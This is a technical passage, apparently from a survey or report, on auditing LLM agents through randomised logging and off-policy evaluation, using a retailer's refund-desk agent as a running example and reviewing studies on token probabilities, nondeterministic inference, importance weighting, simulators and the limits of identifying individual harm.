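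The operator can also randomise after the reasoning has finished, treating the model's call as a proposal. Suppose each proposal is carried out with probability 0.9 and the other action is taken otherwise. Of the 3,000 claims on which the model proposes a refund, about 2,700 get one, and 54 of these are wrongful payments. Of the 7,000 on which it proposes escalation, about 700 get a refund, and 14 of these are wrongful. The estimated rate of wrongful payments if every claim were refunded is (54/0.9 + 14/0.1) / 10,000, or 2%. This works even if the model proposes refunds more often for honest claims, because every claim has at least a 0.1 chance of a refund. The estimate loses some precision because the 700 refunds that the model did not propose each get a weight of 10.

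### Settings that change the probabilities

The probability a model assigns to a token can differ from the probability that the server chooses it. With *greedy decoding*, the server always chooses the most likely token, so a token to which the model assigns 0.6 is chosen with probability 1. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models* collected its logs this way, using two wordings of the prompt for variety. For comparison, it also tested importance weighting methods, but gave them the model's token probabilities instead of the probabilities with which the server had chosen the logged actions.

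*Top-p sampling* is a milder restriction. The server keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to at least p, drops the rest, and rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 1. In *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) tested OpenAI models without setting p, and the responses listed it as 0.98. Suppose that, when naming a tool, the model gives "refund" a probability of 0.985 and "escalate" 0.015. "Refund" alone exceeds 0.98, so the server drops "escalate" and the agent never escalates, although the model's probabilities suggest that it would do so about once in 67 claims.

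Rescaling also raises the probabilities of the remaining tokens, by up to 2% each when p is 0.98. Ignoring this could make the calculated probability of a 100-token text wrong by a factor of up to 7.5. *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Zhou and Lan, 2026) recommends that the server report probabilities from the distribution it actually sampled from, and that the tokens themselves be saved, because splitting the finished text into tokens again can give a different sequence.

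### Servers that give different answers to the same request

Even greedy decoding is not fully repeatable in practice. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) describes sending the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a Qwen model 1,000 times with greedy decoding and getting 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City".

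The cause is rounding. Computers keep only a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. For example, adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, but doing the subtraction first gives 0.1. Servers process many users' requests in batches, and the batch size affects the order of the additions. When two tokens are almost tied, a tiny difference in the totals can change which one the model outputs.

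An auditor cannot use this variation as a natural experiment, because nobody knows the probability of each answer, which depends on how busy the server was. Server load might also be related to the outcome. For example, a retailer's agent could be busiest just after Christmas, when the mix of honest and false claims may also differ.

Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the calculations so that the order of addition no longer depended on the batch, and all 1,000 answers came out the same. In a speed test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 55 seconds instead of 26, or 42 after some improvement. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes building on this work in SGLang, an open-source program for running models. A repeatable server makes old outputs easier to check but does not by itself provide overlap.

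Rounding also affects operators who did not save the probabilities when the agent acted and try to recompute them later. Reinforcement learning provides good evidence of this, because developers commonly generate text with one program and train the model with another. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) compares the two programs' probabilities for the same text and model weights. The average difference was small, but for a few tokens one program's probability was about 2.7 times the other's. In one example, the program used for training would have put a colon and a line break where the other had written "that".

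The errors can be much worse in *mixture-of-experts* models, which send each token through only some of their internal subnetworks. In *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) calculated the ratio between each token's recomputed probability and its probability when it was sampled. For one trained mixture-of-experts model, the mean squared ratio was above 20 per token. It would have been 1 if the two programs had agreed. A small number of tokens with extreme ratios produced this result, and a major reason for those ratios was that the programs had chosen different subnetworks. In an ordinary model used for comparison, the differences stayed close to zero.

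They also show that the ratio depends on how confident the model is:

ratio = p + (1 − p) × d

where p is the recomputed probability and d is the recomputed odds divided by the original odds. If d is 3, the ratio is 2 for a token with p = 0.5, but only 1.002 for a token with p = 0.999. Recomputing is therefore fairly safe for a confident tool call, but that conditional probability is the one that misled the auditor of "always refund". For the uncertain tokens in the reasoning, the operator needs to save the probability at the moment of sampling.

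### Access to token probabilities

An operator that runs an open model on its own servers can save every token and its probability. Many companies instead pay a developer to run the model, and they see only what the developer returns.

On OpenAI's developer forum, users in the thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* found that several models from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4 returned probabilities for the tokens they had written, but requests for the alternative tokens at each step often failed. According to an error message quoted in the thread, token probabilities "are not supported with reasoning models". A user in another thread, *GPT-5.1/5.2*, got them with reasoning turned off, but not when the answer had to follow a fixed data format. This is a serious gap for agents because software often needs their decisions in such a format to carry them out.

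Among its newer models, OpenAI offers the option to turn reasoning off for GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Terra, but not for GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol. According to EvoLink, a vendor that provides access to AI models, GPT-6 Astra rejects all requests for token probabilities.

Google's users have reported similar losses. *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)* reports that neither model returned token log probabilities, although the older Gemini 2.5 Flash did. *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* describes the feature working for preview versions of Gemini 3 until it suddenly began to produce errors. *Missing logprobs support in Next Gen "Interactions" API (GenerationConfig_2)* reports finding no setting for it in one of Google's newer interfaces. Users' reports are weaker evidence than official documentation, and developers can restore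 a feature as quickly as they remove it. But an auditing rule based on token probabilities would depend on a feature that customers cannot count on.

A more basic obstacle is that developers often return only a summary of a model's reasoning or nothing at all, and a customer cannot multiply the probabilities of tokens it never sees. When Ezaki and colleagues asked GPT-6 Sol for summaries, they received them for only 49% of answers in one study and 34% in another. Resampling works without the reasoning because it only requires counting the final calls, but the operator has to do it before the developer changes the model. Only one of the six models that Ezaki and colleagues tested had a name that specified a dated version.

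### Models asked to choose at random

A simpler option is to instruct the agent to escalate 1% of claims at random. The operator could then record a probability of 0.01 for each escalation. Ezaki and colleagues tested almost exactly this by giving models made-up customer requests one at a time and telling them to send about 1% to human review, chosen at random regardless of content.

When the requests had no identifying number, none of the four models selected any of them in 384 attempts. Ezaki and colleagues then gave each model 1,008 requests with random identifiers. GPT-6 Sol selected 9, close to 1%, but these were 5 of the 6 requests whose identifiers were in the lowest 1% of possible values and 4 of the 13 whose last digits were similarly low. In a fresh set of 1,008 requests, it selected 17, all from the 18 with the lowest identifiers. The other models selected too few in the first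 set. GPT-6 Luna selected 4, Claude Sonnet 5 selected 2, and Gemini 3.8 Flash selected none.

Choosing the lowest 1% of identifiers for review is a fair lottery if the identifiers are random and nobody can influence them, and companies assign users to online experiments with a similar calculation. But nobody had specified this rule, and its results depended on the kind of identifier. Many systems use identifiers that begin with the time of creation. When Ezaki and colleagues used such identifiers, all from one day in September 2026 and written as plain digits, Sol selected 37 of 48 requests under the 1% policy and none under a 0.5% policy. The date put every identifier's value at roughly 0.6% of the maximum, below one target and above the other. With hyphens in the same identifiers, Sol selected none.

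A recorded probability of 0.01 would have been false in all these cases. Anyone who knew the rule and could influence the identifiers could have avoided review. When told not to use the identifier or any other part of the request, the models stopped selecting requests altogether instead of randomising.

The models did much better when each request came with a random number. They received no instructions on how to use it, but all four followed it in at least 1,004 of 1,008 cases. Only six numbers were low enough to require a review, and every model selected all six requests. When an action is rare, however, overall agreement can be high even if many of the selected cases are wrong. Gemini also selected four requests whose numbers were too high, so 4 of its 10 reviews did not come from the random draw.

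Ezaki and colleagues recommend generating random numbers in trusted code and giving the model a new one for each decision. They note that the code could also select the action directly, though they did not test this. For an audit log, direct selection is better because the recorded probability is exact and does not depend on the model following the number.

### A randomiser over permitted actions

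The resulting design lets the language model do everything except make the final draw. At the refund desk, it would work as follows:

1. When the agent reaches the payment decision, the software saves the chat, the photographs, the order history, the results of earlier tool calls, and the model's version and settings.
2. Ordinary code lists the possible actions and removes any that the retailer's rules forbid for this claim. If only one remains, the software takes it and records a probability of 1, which tells the auditor that there is no overlap.
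3. The model reasons about the claim and proposes one of the permitted actions. If its text doesn't clearly name one, the software records a default proposal, such as escalation.
4. A fixed rule assigns the probabilities. With K permitted actions, the proposed action gets 1 − ε + ε/K and each of the others gets ε/K. If ε is 0.2 and there are two actions, the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1.
5. The randomiser draws a number that neither the customer nor the model can see or influence, and uses it to select the action.
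6. The software writes the record, checks that the action is still permitted, and carries it out. If a later rule blocks or replaces the action, the software records that separately and leaves the original draw unchanged.
7. The agent learns which action to take and only then writes to the customer. Otherwise it might promise a refund that the randomiser has just sent to an employee.
8. After a fixed waiting period, which is the same for every action, the software adds the outcome.

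Several of these steps follow Li's test system, which removes forbidden calls before choosing and checks permission again just before acting. Li also uses the rule in step 4, but favours the cheapest permitted action rather than a model's proposal. Li's records include the probability of every permitted action, and the software that reads them rejects any record whose probabilities don't fit the stated rule. Li requires the logged figure to be the actual sampling probability, "not a language-model confidence".

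A record for one claim might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | Claim 48213, payment step, 3 March 2026 |
| Context | Links to the saved chat, photograph, order history and tool results |
| Model and settings | Model version, prompt version and sampling settings |
| Possible actions | Approve, escalate, send a replacement |
| Permitted actions | Approve, escalate (the kettle is out of stock) |
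| Model's proposal | Approve |
| Probabilities | Approve 0.9, escalate 0.1 |
| Random number | 0.934 (below 0.9 means approve) |
| Action drawn | Escalate |
| Action carried out | Escalate |
| Outcome | Employee paid $85; returned box found empty on 13 April |

This record has a weight of 10 for "escalate every claim" and 0 for "always follow the agent's proposal". The auditor can calculate both weights without token probabilities or access to the model's reasoning.

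The same log can help evaluate a new model at the payment step. An analyst gives the new model each saved context, without the old model's reasoning, and asks for one proposal. If the proposal matches the action the randomiser drew, the weight is 1 divided by the logged probability, μ(a | x). Otherwise it is 0. The new model makes a matching proposal with probability π(a | x), so the weight averages π(a | x)/μ(a | x), which is the correct importance weight. The analyst can reduce noise by asking for several proposals per claim and dividing the share that match by the logged probability.

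This estimates what would happen if the new model made only the payment decision and the old model handled the rest of the conversation. To evaluate a new model that also handles the earlier steps differently, the retailer would have to list and randomise the choices at those steps too, such as whether to ask for a second photograph.

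## Tests on language models and agents

Researchers have tested parts of this design separately. They have reweighted language models' responses, logged exact probabilities for simulated tool calls, and estimated the effects of tool use on real people. None of these tests logged exact probabilities from a language-model agent working with real users.

### Reweighting whole responses

In *Causal Judge Evaluation*, Landesberg and Narayan (2025) treated each complete response as one action. They used 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people chat with anonymous models. The logging policy was the open model Llama 3.3 70B. The four target policies were the same model with a different random seed, the same model with a different system prompt, the larger Llama 3.1 405B, and a deliberately unhelpful version. All five policies answered every prompt and GPT-5 scored every response, so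 Landesberg and Narayan could check each estimate against the policy's actual average score.

Landesberg and Narayan compared reweighting with a form of re-running, in which the target policy writes new responses and a cheap judge, GPT-4.1 nano, scores them. Because a judge's scores can be consistently too high or too low, they *calibrated* the judge by fitting a curve that converts its scores into predicted GPT-5 scores, using a sample of logged responses that GPT-5 had scored. The best version also accounted for response length, because judges often favour long answers.

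| Method | Pairs of policies in the right order |
|---|---|
| Self-normalised weighting | 38% |
| Weighting with calibrated scores and adjusted weights | 47% |
| Doubly robust, raw weights | 78% |
| Fresh responses, uncalibrated judge | 91% |
| Doubly robust, adjusted weights | 94% |
| Fresh responses, calibrated judge | 94% |

Guessing would get 50% of the pairs right, so weighting was not useful for ranking these policies. The best doubly robust version did well, but it also used fresh responses. Landesberg and Narayan concluded that its weighted correction added noise rather than information.

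When the judge scored fresh responses without calibration, the 95% confidence intervals never contained the true score. Even with calibration, its scores for the unhelpful policy were too high by 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1, because the calibration curve was based on responses from a model meant to be helpful. A small sample of GPT-5 scores for each target policy is enough to detect such an error.

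The test also used another model's scores, from GPT-5, as the ground truth. GPT-5 can score a new reply to an old prompt, but it cannot determine whether a customer's box would have been empty. An auditor checking for wrongful payments therefore cannot simply switch to the method that performed best.

### Why a high effective sample size misled

The raw weights were extremely uneven. For the three policies that differed from the logging policy, the effective sample size was between 0.4% and 0.7% of the log, or about 20 to 35 responses. Landesberg and Narayan then replaced each weight with a value that could only rise or only fall as the judge's score increased, and blended these versions to reduce the variance. This raised the effective sample size to between 82% and 95%, but the rankings were still no better than chance.

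The adjustment had made the weights nearly equal. For the policy with the new system prompt, an effective sample size of 95.4% means the weights had a standard deviation of only 0.22 around an average of 1. With such weights, the estimate can differ from the plain average of the log by at most 0.22 standard deviations of the scores. Every target policy therefore gets an estimate close to the logging policy's own score. This probably explains why, with the unhelpful policy left out, adjusted weighting had about the same average error as fresh responses (0.025 against 0.026). If the remaining policies are about equally good, giving them all the same score produces small errors but doesn't show which policy is better.

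Landesberg and Narayan explain the failure with a lower limit on the standard error, which they call the *coverage-limited efficiency* bound. Let T be a set of responses that are typical of the target policy. The target policy produces a response in T with probability α, and the logging policy does so with probability β. If the outcome has a variance of at least σ² for every response in T, the variance of the weighted average over n records is at least σ²/n times the average squared weight, counting only records in T. That average works out as

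E[w² for responses in T] = (α²/β) × (1 + χ²)

where χ² measures how unevenly the weights are spread within T, and is zero if they are all equal. Taking the square root gives

standard error ≥ σα / √(βn) × √(1 + χ²)

In the refund example, T for "escalate every claim" is the set of escalations, so α is 1 and β is 0.1. Every escalated claim has the same weight, so χ² is 0. The outcome has a standard deviation of about 0.07, so with 10,000 claims the limit is 0.07/√1,000, or about 0.22 percentage points. This equals the standard error found earlier, so weighting achieves the bound in this simple case. The auditor can lower the limit only with more claims or more frequent escalation.

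For the language models, Landesberg and Narayan defined T so that it contained 90% of the target policy's responses. Of the logged responses, 49% fell in T for the new system prompt, 26% for the unhelpful policy and 19% for the 405B model. They recommend against relying on a log when this share is below 70%.

But coverage in this sense explains only part of the problem. A share of 19% still leaves more than 900 logged responses in T, and the coverage term for the 405B model is 0.9/√0.19, or about 2.1. Landesberg and Narayan report that the bound inflates standard errors by a factor of 24 to 61 for these policies. If that factor is the product of the coverage and unevenness terms, most of it must come from unevenness. The policy with the new system prompt had the best coverage of the three but the largest factor, which also suggests that unevenness matters more. Unevenness can arise even when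 two models write the same kind of answer, because they can give any exact wording very different probabilities.

### What recorded probabilities would fix

The copy of the logging policy served as a check because it had the same model and prompt. Every importance weight should have been 1 and the effective sample size 100%, but the raw effective sample size was 26%.

Landesberg and Narayan recomputed the probabilities afterwards by *teacher forcing*, feeding a finished response back into a model and reading the probability of each token. They blame rounding and variation between calls to the provider's servers, sources of error that affect anyone who recomputes probabilities later. They had to drop 39 of their 5,000 prompts because the calculation failed or returned nothing. Among companies that host open models, they found only one that supported teacher forcing reliably, and OpenAI, Anthropic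 and Google did not offer it for chat models.

Saving each token's probability at generation would fix the logging policy's part of the weight. The target policy's part would still need teacher forcing, because the new model did not write the logged text and its probability of doing so has to be calculated. Better records also would not increase the overlap between what the two models tend to write. Landesberg and Narayan say that they cannot cleanly separate the damage caused by bad probabilities from the damage caused by poor overlap. They argue that if bad probabilities had been the only problem, adjusting the weights should have improved the rankings more. That argument is weak, because the adjustment flattened the weights without making the probabilities more accurate. A stronger reason to suspect poor overlap is that small differences between the models' token probabilities multiply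 over a long text.

A randomiser that chooses from a short list avoids both problems, because it draws each action with an exactly known probability and the same few actions recur thousands of times. Landesberg and Narayan expect reweighting to still work for short outputs, nearly identical policies and choices between tools.

Some evidence also suggests that overlap is better for single steps than for whole runs. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) compares an agent before and after further training on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. The original model gave the trained agent's individual actions only somewhat lower probabilities than it gave its own, and the two ranges overlapped substantially. This suggests that a log from one version of an agent may contain many of the steps the next version would take, though the comparison was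 not a test of off-policy evaluation.

### Exact probabilities for simulated tool calls

The closest thing to a prototype is Li's test system, which the refund design borrowed its permission checks from. Li built eleven simulated tools for three office jobs: reading documents, closing support tickets and applying customer discounts. At each decision, the software took the cheapest permitted call with probability 0.7, and otherwise picked at random from all the permitted options, including doing nothing. The system didn't use a language model, so it tests the statistics separately from the difficulties of getting probabilities out of a model.

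Each decision earned 1 point for verified success and lost 2 points for an unsafe outcome, such as closing a ticket without a current approval. The score also included a small deduction. Li used the log to estimate the average score of each of seven target policies, then ran each policy on the same tasks to find its true score. The table gives the average error over five repetitions.

| Condition | Direct method | Inverse propensity weighting | Self-normalised weighting | Doubly robust |
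|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, with some out-of-date information | 0.014 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.013 |
| Random draws in 5% of decisions instead of 30% | 0.052 | 0.073 | 0.041 | 0.033 |
| Changed conditions | 0.077 | 0.024 | 0.021 | 0.019 |

Cutting exploration from 30% to 5% more than doubled the error of plain weighting. With four permitted options, for example, this cut raises the largest possible weight from about 13 to 80. The direct method also did worse because its outcome model had fewer examples of unusual choices to learn from.

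Under changed conditions, services failed more often, approvals were more often out of date, and 12% of tasks lost their permission between the agent's choice of action and the call. The outcome model, trained on the old conditions, was badly wrong, but the doubly robust estimator corrected its errors using a log from the new conditions. This result is encouraging for an auditor with an old model and a recent log, but it doesn't show that an old log can predict results under new conditions.

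These errors matter because the differences between policies were also small. Under normal conditions, the two best policies scored 0.512 and 0.503, a gap of 0.009. The doubly robust error of 0.013 is larger than that gap, though errors that affect both policies alike would cancel in a comparison. Under a policy of hand-written rules, 0.87% of tasks had unsafe outcomes. With a penalty of 2 for each, these outcomes lowered the policy's score by about 0.017, so an error of 0.013 could hide most of the harm. An auditor should therefore estimate the rate of unsafe outcomes separately instead of relying on an overall score.

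Li later found that the comparison had been unfair to the direct method. The original outcome model predicted success and unsafe outcomes, then subtracted each tool's list price, even though the simulation charged nothing for a call that lost its permission at the last moment. The doubly robust estimator used the actual scores in its correction, so it was correcting an error that a more careful analyst would have avoided.

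Li ran 30 more tests with a model that predicted the complete score. In the setting with a simple linear model, the direct method's error fell from 0.087 to 0.014, while the doubly robust error was 0.027. The doubly robust estimator was still more accurate in the other five settings, including changed conditions, where its error was 0.023 and the direct method's was 0.095. The correction therefore adds some noise when the model is already good, but prevents a large error when the model is bad in a way nobody has noticed.

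### Improvements that the log could not certify

Li also used 1,930 requests from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a public test in which a system must pick the right function or recognise that none applies. The data set contains all the correct answers, but Li revealed the result of only one randomly drawn choice per request so that the data resembled an agent's log.

On requests held back from training, a learned policy chose correctly 86% of the time, against 70% for a baseline that matched words in the request to words in the function's description. Li then tested whether one could establish from a log alone that any new policy was an improvement, using a confidence interval that assumes nothing about outcomes except their range. In 15 runs, the interval's lower end was never above zero, so the method certified no improvement.

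The interval extends on each side of the estimate by

√[ ln(2/δ) / (2n²) × Σᵢ Rᵢ² ]

where 1 − δ is the confidence level and Rᵢ is the range of the weighted correction that record i could contribute. Rᵢ is zero when both policies choose the same action. Suppose there are 100 requests, the policies disagree on half of them, and Rᵢ is 10 for each of those. At 95% confidence, the interval extends 0.96 on either side, on a scale that runs from −1 for a wrong call to 1 for a right one. Narrowing this to 0.1 would take about 9,200 requests.

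Li had far fewer requests outside the training data, at most 386. Requests that shared functions had to stay together to keep the test fair, and this put 1,544 of them in the training data. An ordinary standard error would give a narrower interval than this very cautious formula. But a retailer with a few hundred randomised claims could easily be in the same position, with a safer policy available and no proof from the log that it is safer.

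Five of the runs also left some functions out of the log. Li dealt with this by making the new policy keep the baseline's choice wherever the two disagreed and the log lacked data on either choice. The log was then enough to determine the difference between the two policies in all five runs, apart from sampling error. However, the revised policy also keeps any harmful choices the baseline makes in those cases.

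### A health coach with seven users

*Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (Ozolcer and Bae, 2025) uses data from real users, but without recorded action probabilities. Seven students used a health coach built on a Qwen model that could analyse their Apple Health data with code, search the web and send emails. They rated 280 of its 350 replies from one to five stars.

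Ozolcer and Bae trained classifiers to estimate how likely the coach was to use a tool and to write a detailed answer. The estimated probabilities of tool use were off by about 16 percentage points on average. An error of that size greatly changes the weight given to a rare action. If the coach used a tool with probability 0.10 and the classifier estimated 0.26, the weight would be 3.8 instead of 10.

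Ozolcer and Bae compared a policy of always using a tool with one of never using a tool. Always using a tool scored higher on a combined measure, at 0.304 (95% confidence interval 0.001 to 0.524) against 0.044. The combined measure gave more weight to satisfaction for students with low health literacy and more to successful tool use for the others. Always using a tool scored slightly lower on the two simpler measures, at 0.229 against 0.328 on an objective measure of the coach's performance and −0.654 against −0.623 on satisfaction. The average gain therefore depends on how they combined the measures.

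Despite the overall gain, always using a tool appeared to hurt students with low health literacy and high confidence in their own abilities. It lowered their estimated satisfaction by 1.44 standard deviations and the objective measure by 0.315. Students with high literacy and low confidence gained on both. Ozolcer and Bae conclude that evaluations should report results for each group, which is good advice for any audit of harm.

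But their data cannot show that this particular group would suffer. Seven students in four groups average fewer than two per group, so a group could be one student who disliked charts. The confidence intervals came from resampling 23 sessions, which shows how much the results vary between sessions but not how they would change with seven other students. Exact probabilities would have removed the classifiers' error, but the study would still have needed many more students.

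### Comparing only the runs that used a tool

The same students rated replies that used a tool 4.02 stars on average, against 4.38 for the rest. The coach may have used tools mainly for difficult requests, so the difference doesn't show that tools annoyed the students.

One improvement is to run an agent on each task twice, once with the tool available and once without, and compare the pairs in which the agent used the tool. Both runs in a pair use the same task, so difficulty can't explain the difference. This comparison can still give badly wrong results, as Zhang (2026) shows in *What Does a Skill Actually Do?*, a review of how researchers evaluate tools and reusable instructions for agents.

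Suppose an agent handles 1,000 identical claims and gets half of them right, with or without a parcel-tracking tool. It calls the tool only after finding the order number, which it finds only in runs that end well. All 500 runs that used the tool therefore succeed, while the matching runs without it succeed half the time. The tool appears to raise the success rate by 50 percentage points, although it makes no difference. If the agent had instead called the tool only in runs that had already gone wrong, the tool would have appeared to lower the rate by 50 points.

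Write Y₁ and Y₀ for the outcomes with and without the tool available, μ₁ and μ₀ for their averages over many runs of the same task, and R = 1 for a run in which the agent used the tool. Zhang splits the comparison into three parts:

E[Y₁ − Y₀ | R = 1] = E[μ₁ − μ₀ | R = 1] + E[Y₁ − μ₁ | R = 1] − E[Y₀ − μ₀ | R = 1]

The term with μ₁ − μ₀ is the real effect of having the tool available on those tasks. The next term is the luck of the runs in which the agent used the tool, which was 50 points in the example. The last term is the luck of the matching runs, and it is zero if the two runs are independent. Starting both runs from the same random seed can make the two kinds of luck cancel, but this is unreliable because the prompts differ once one of them mentions the tool.

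The choice of comparison can reverse the result. Zhang reports that Cho and Park found that agents did better in runs where they retrieved a set of reusable instructions than in runs where they did not. But when Cho and Park paired the runs that retrieved the instructions with runs of the same tasks without them, agents did worse with the instructions.

A randomiser avoids the problem by allowing or blocking each call to the tool at random, just as the agent is about to make it. The two groups are then alike in everything that happened before the call, including luck. This also measures the effect of the call itself, whereas removing the tool altogether changes the prompt as well, and Zhang notes that a tool's description alone can alter what an agent does.

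### Weighting by meaning

Some researchers have tried to do without action probabilities. In *OTROPE*, Xiang, Zhang and Cai (2026) weight old responses by how similar in meaning they are to the new model's responses. They compare meanings using *embeddings*, lists of numbers that a language model assigns to texts so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers.

Suppose 80% of an old model's replies are brief apologies and 20% are detailed explanations, while a new model writes equal numbers of each. Each old apology should then count for 0.5/0.8, or 0.625, and each old explanation for 0.5/0.2, or 2.5, even though the new model never repeats an old reply word for word. Xiang and colleagues do this without sorting replies into types. They look for the weights that make the old replies match the new ones with the least total movement between embeddings, a calculation known as *optimal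 transport*. They then use the weights in a formula much like the doubly robust one:

estimate = (1/N) Σⱼ m(z′ⱼ) + Σᵢ wᵢ (yᵢ − m(zᵢ))

Here z′ⱼ is one of N new prompt-response pairs, zᵢ is an old pair that people have judged, yᵢ is their judgment, m is the prediction of a group of small language models, and the weights add up to 1.

Xiang and colleagues tested the method by estimating how often people preferred a model's answers to those of other models. On Chatbot Arena data, the estimate for GPT-4 was off by 0.049 on average, compared with 0.088 for a doubly robust estimator. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the errors were 0.010 and 0.065. On another data set, the errors for Claude 3.5 Sonnet were 0.103 and 0.125, a small difference given a standard deviation of 0.077 over ten repetitions. The models' probabilities were unavailable, so the other estimators had to use weights from a classifier. The test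 therefore shows that matching by meaning can be more accurate than using estimated probabilities, but it did not compare the method with estimators that use recorded probabilities.

In exchange, the method assumes that responses with similar embeddings also have similar prediction errors. This is risky for an agent's actions. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* warns that embeddings can place texts close together even though they lead to completely different results. For example, "I have refunded your $85" and "I have not refunded your $85" differ by only one word. The method also needs a different kind of overlap, in which every sort of response from the new model has close neighbours among the old model's responses. If the old agent never escalated a gift-card claim, the log contains no suitable neighbour for a reply that escalates one.

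The error may also shrink slowly as data is added. One term in the error bound shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/d), where n is the number of judged responses and d is roughly the number of independent ways in which responses vary. If d is 10, ten times as many judgments would cut this term by only 21%, compared with 68% for the error of an ordinary average. Xiang and colleagues have so far developed the method only for single responses, not for conversations or sequences of actions.

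### Simulators learned from logs

*Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* replaces the agent's environment with a simulator trained on old runs. The new agent chooses an action, the simulator generates a compressed version of what the agent would see next, and the agent chooses again. Separate parts of the simulator predict the reward at each step and when the run ends. The results of many simulated runs are averaged to estimate the new agent's performance. The new agent also guides the simulation towards situations that fit its own behaviour, which requires access to its model's internals that a company renting a closed model could not provide.

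The tests covered question answering, simulated science experiments, household tasks and online shopping. In five of the six comparisons, the simulator ranked five versions of one agent, which took random actions 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the time. The rank correlation with the true order ranged from 0.67 to 0.90, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0.90 is a ranking of five with two neighbours swapped. The sixth comparison pooled ten versions of two differently trained agents and had a rank correlation of 0.81.

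Five versions are too few for much confidence. For one set of household tasks, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation ran from −0.91 to 1.00. The comparison was also fairly easy, since an agent that acts at random half the time should usually do worse than one that never does. Self-normalised weighting averaged 0.48 and plain weighting −0.61, although both used the token probabilities of the recorded actions under the logging model. The weights for whole runs varied so much that a single run could dominate an estimate. These results are therefore weak evidence about single choices from a short list, where the weights stay far smaller.

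A simulator can also rank agents correctly but measure their harm badly. If one agent would make 50 wrongful payments and another 185, a simulator that predicts 500 and 510 ranks them correctly but greatly overstates both counts. No error bound covers the complete simulation, and errors can build up from step to step. The method assumes that the simulator responds realistically to actions that are rare in the log, which are often the ones an auditor most wants to know about.

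### Branching from a saved state

If the environment is software, an analyst can test such predictions directly by branching from a saved state. Lin, Wu and colleagues (2026) did this in *TRACER* with a data-analysis agent at a large e-commerce company. The agent collects so much text from its tools that software has to shorten its working memory. If the software cuts something the agent needs later, the agent has to call the tool again. Lin and colleagues trained an outcome model to predict how keeping any one tool's output in full would change the amount of text the agent later used and the number of calls it repeated.

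To check the model, they saved the agent's state just before the software shortened the memory, then continued from it in two ways, once with the chosen amounts and once with one tool's output kept in full. They repeated each pair with three random seeds, using the same seed for both branches to reduce noise. The predicted and measured differences had a rank correlation of 0.66. The model was right 84% of the time about whether keeping the output would raise or lower the cost, and it identified 82% of the three outputs that mattered most in each case.

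This is good evidence that an outcome model can learn the consequences of single choices within a long run. However, the consequences were computing costs rather than harm to anyone, and the agent mostly looked things up, which makes its state easier to restore than that of an agent that sends money. Even if the state is restored exactly, the analyst must say which policy makes the later decisions, as Zhang points out. This applies to a randomised log too. If a randomiser blocks a tool call and the old agent carries on, the log shows the effect under the old agent, but a new agent might recover from the missing information better or worse.

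Branching is impossible at the refund desk, but a retailer can still copy the way Lin and colleagues checked their model. An outcome model could predict the result of each randomly escalated claim before the employee decides, and the retailer could then compare the predictions with what happened. Because the claims are drawn at random, they are a fair sample of those the agent would otherwise have approved, once the auditor weights them by their recorded probabilities.

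## Which harms the estimates can identify

An auditor with a good randomised log can estimate how many wrongful payments escalation would have prevented. But someone who complains about an AI agent usually wants to know whether the agent harmed them personally. That is the hardest of the four questions in the table, and a larger log does not make it easier to answer.

| Question | Example at the refund desk | Overlap needed |
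|---|---|---|
| How common would harm be under another policy? | Wrongful payments if the agent escalated every claim | For every action the policy would take |
| How much does harm differ between two policies? | Escalating every claim compared with approving every claim | Wherever the policies differ |
| How much does it differ for one group? | The same comparison for long-standing customers | Wherever the policies differ within the group |
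| Did this choice harm this person? | Whether escalation would have prevented one $85 payment | No amount is enough, because nobody sees both outcomes of one claim |

For the questions about policies and groups, the log must also contain the true probabilities and everyone's outcomes, and each claim's outcome must depend only on how the agent handled that claim. The auditor must be able to identify the group from facts that precede the agent's choice. "Customers who complained" doesn't qualify, because the agent's choice may affect who complains.

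### How many people an action harms

In the original refund log, approval leads to a wrongful payment on 2% of claims and escalation on 0.5%. Some claims may go wrong either way. These could make up anything from none of the claims to 0.5% of them, so between 1.5% and 2% of claims go wrong only if the agent approves them. In general, if harm occurs at rate h₁ under the action taken and h₀ under the alternative, the share harmed by the action lies between

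max(0, h₁ − h₀) and min(h₁, 1 − h₀)

Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, proved that this range cannot be any narrower when the data contain only actions and outcomes.

At the refund desk, the auditor also knows that an employee can wrongly pay a claim only if it is false, and that the agent wrongly pays every false claim it approves. If customers would make the same claims either way, every claim wrongly paid under escalation would also be wrongly paid under approval, so the share harmed by approval is exactly 1.5%. This is also why the auditor could treat the earlier difference of 135 payments as a count of harm. If escalation had caused some wrongful payments that approval would have avoided, the difference would have understated the harm.

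Most decisions lack such a one-way relationship. Suppose the agent also receives delivery complaints, which it either handles itself or passes to an employee. If 30% of customers still have no parcel a week later in both cases, the average effect of the agent's choice is zero. The choice may make no difference to anyone, or the agent may fail 30% of customers whom an employee would have helped, while employees fail a different 30% whom the agent would have helped. The log is consistent with both, so anywhere from none to 30% of customers may be harmed when the agent handles the complaint itself.

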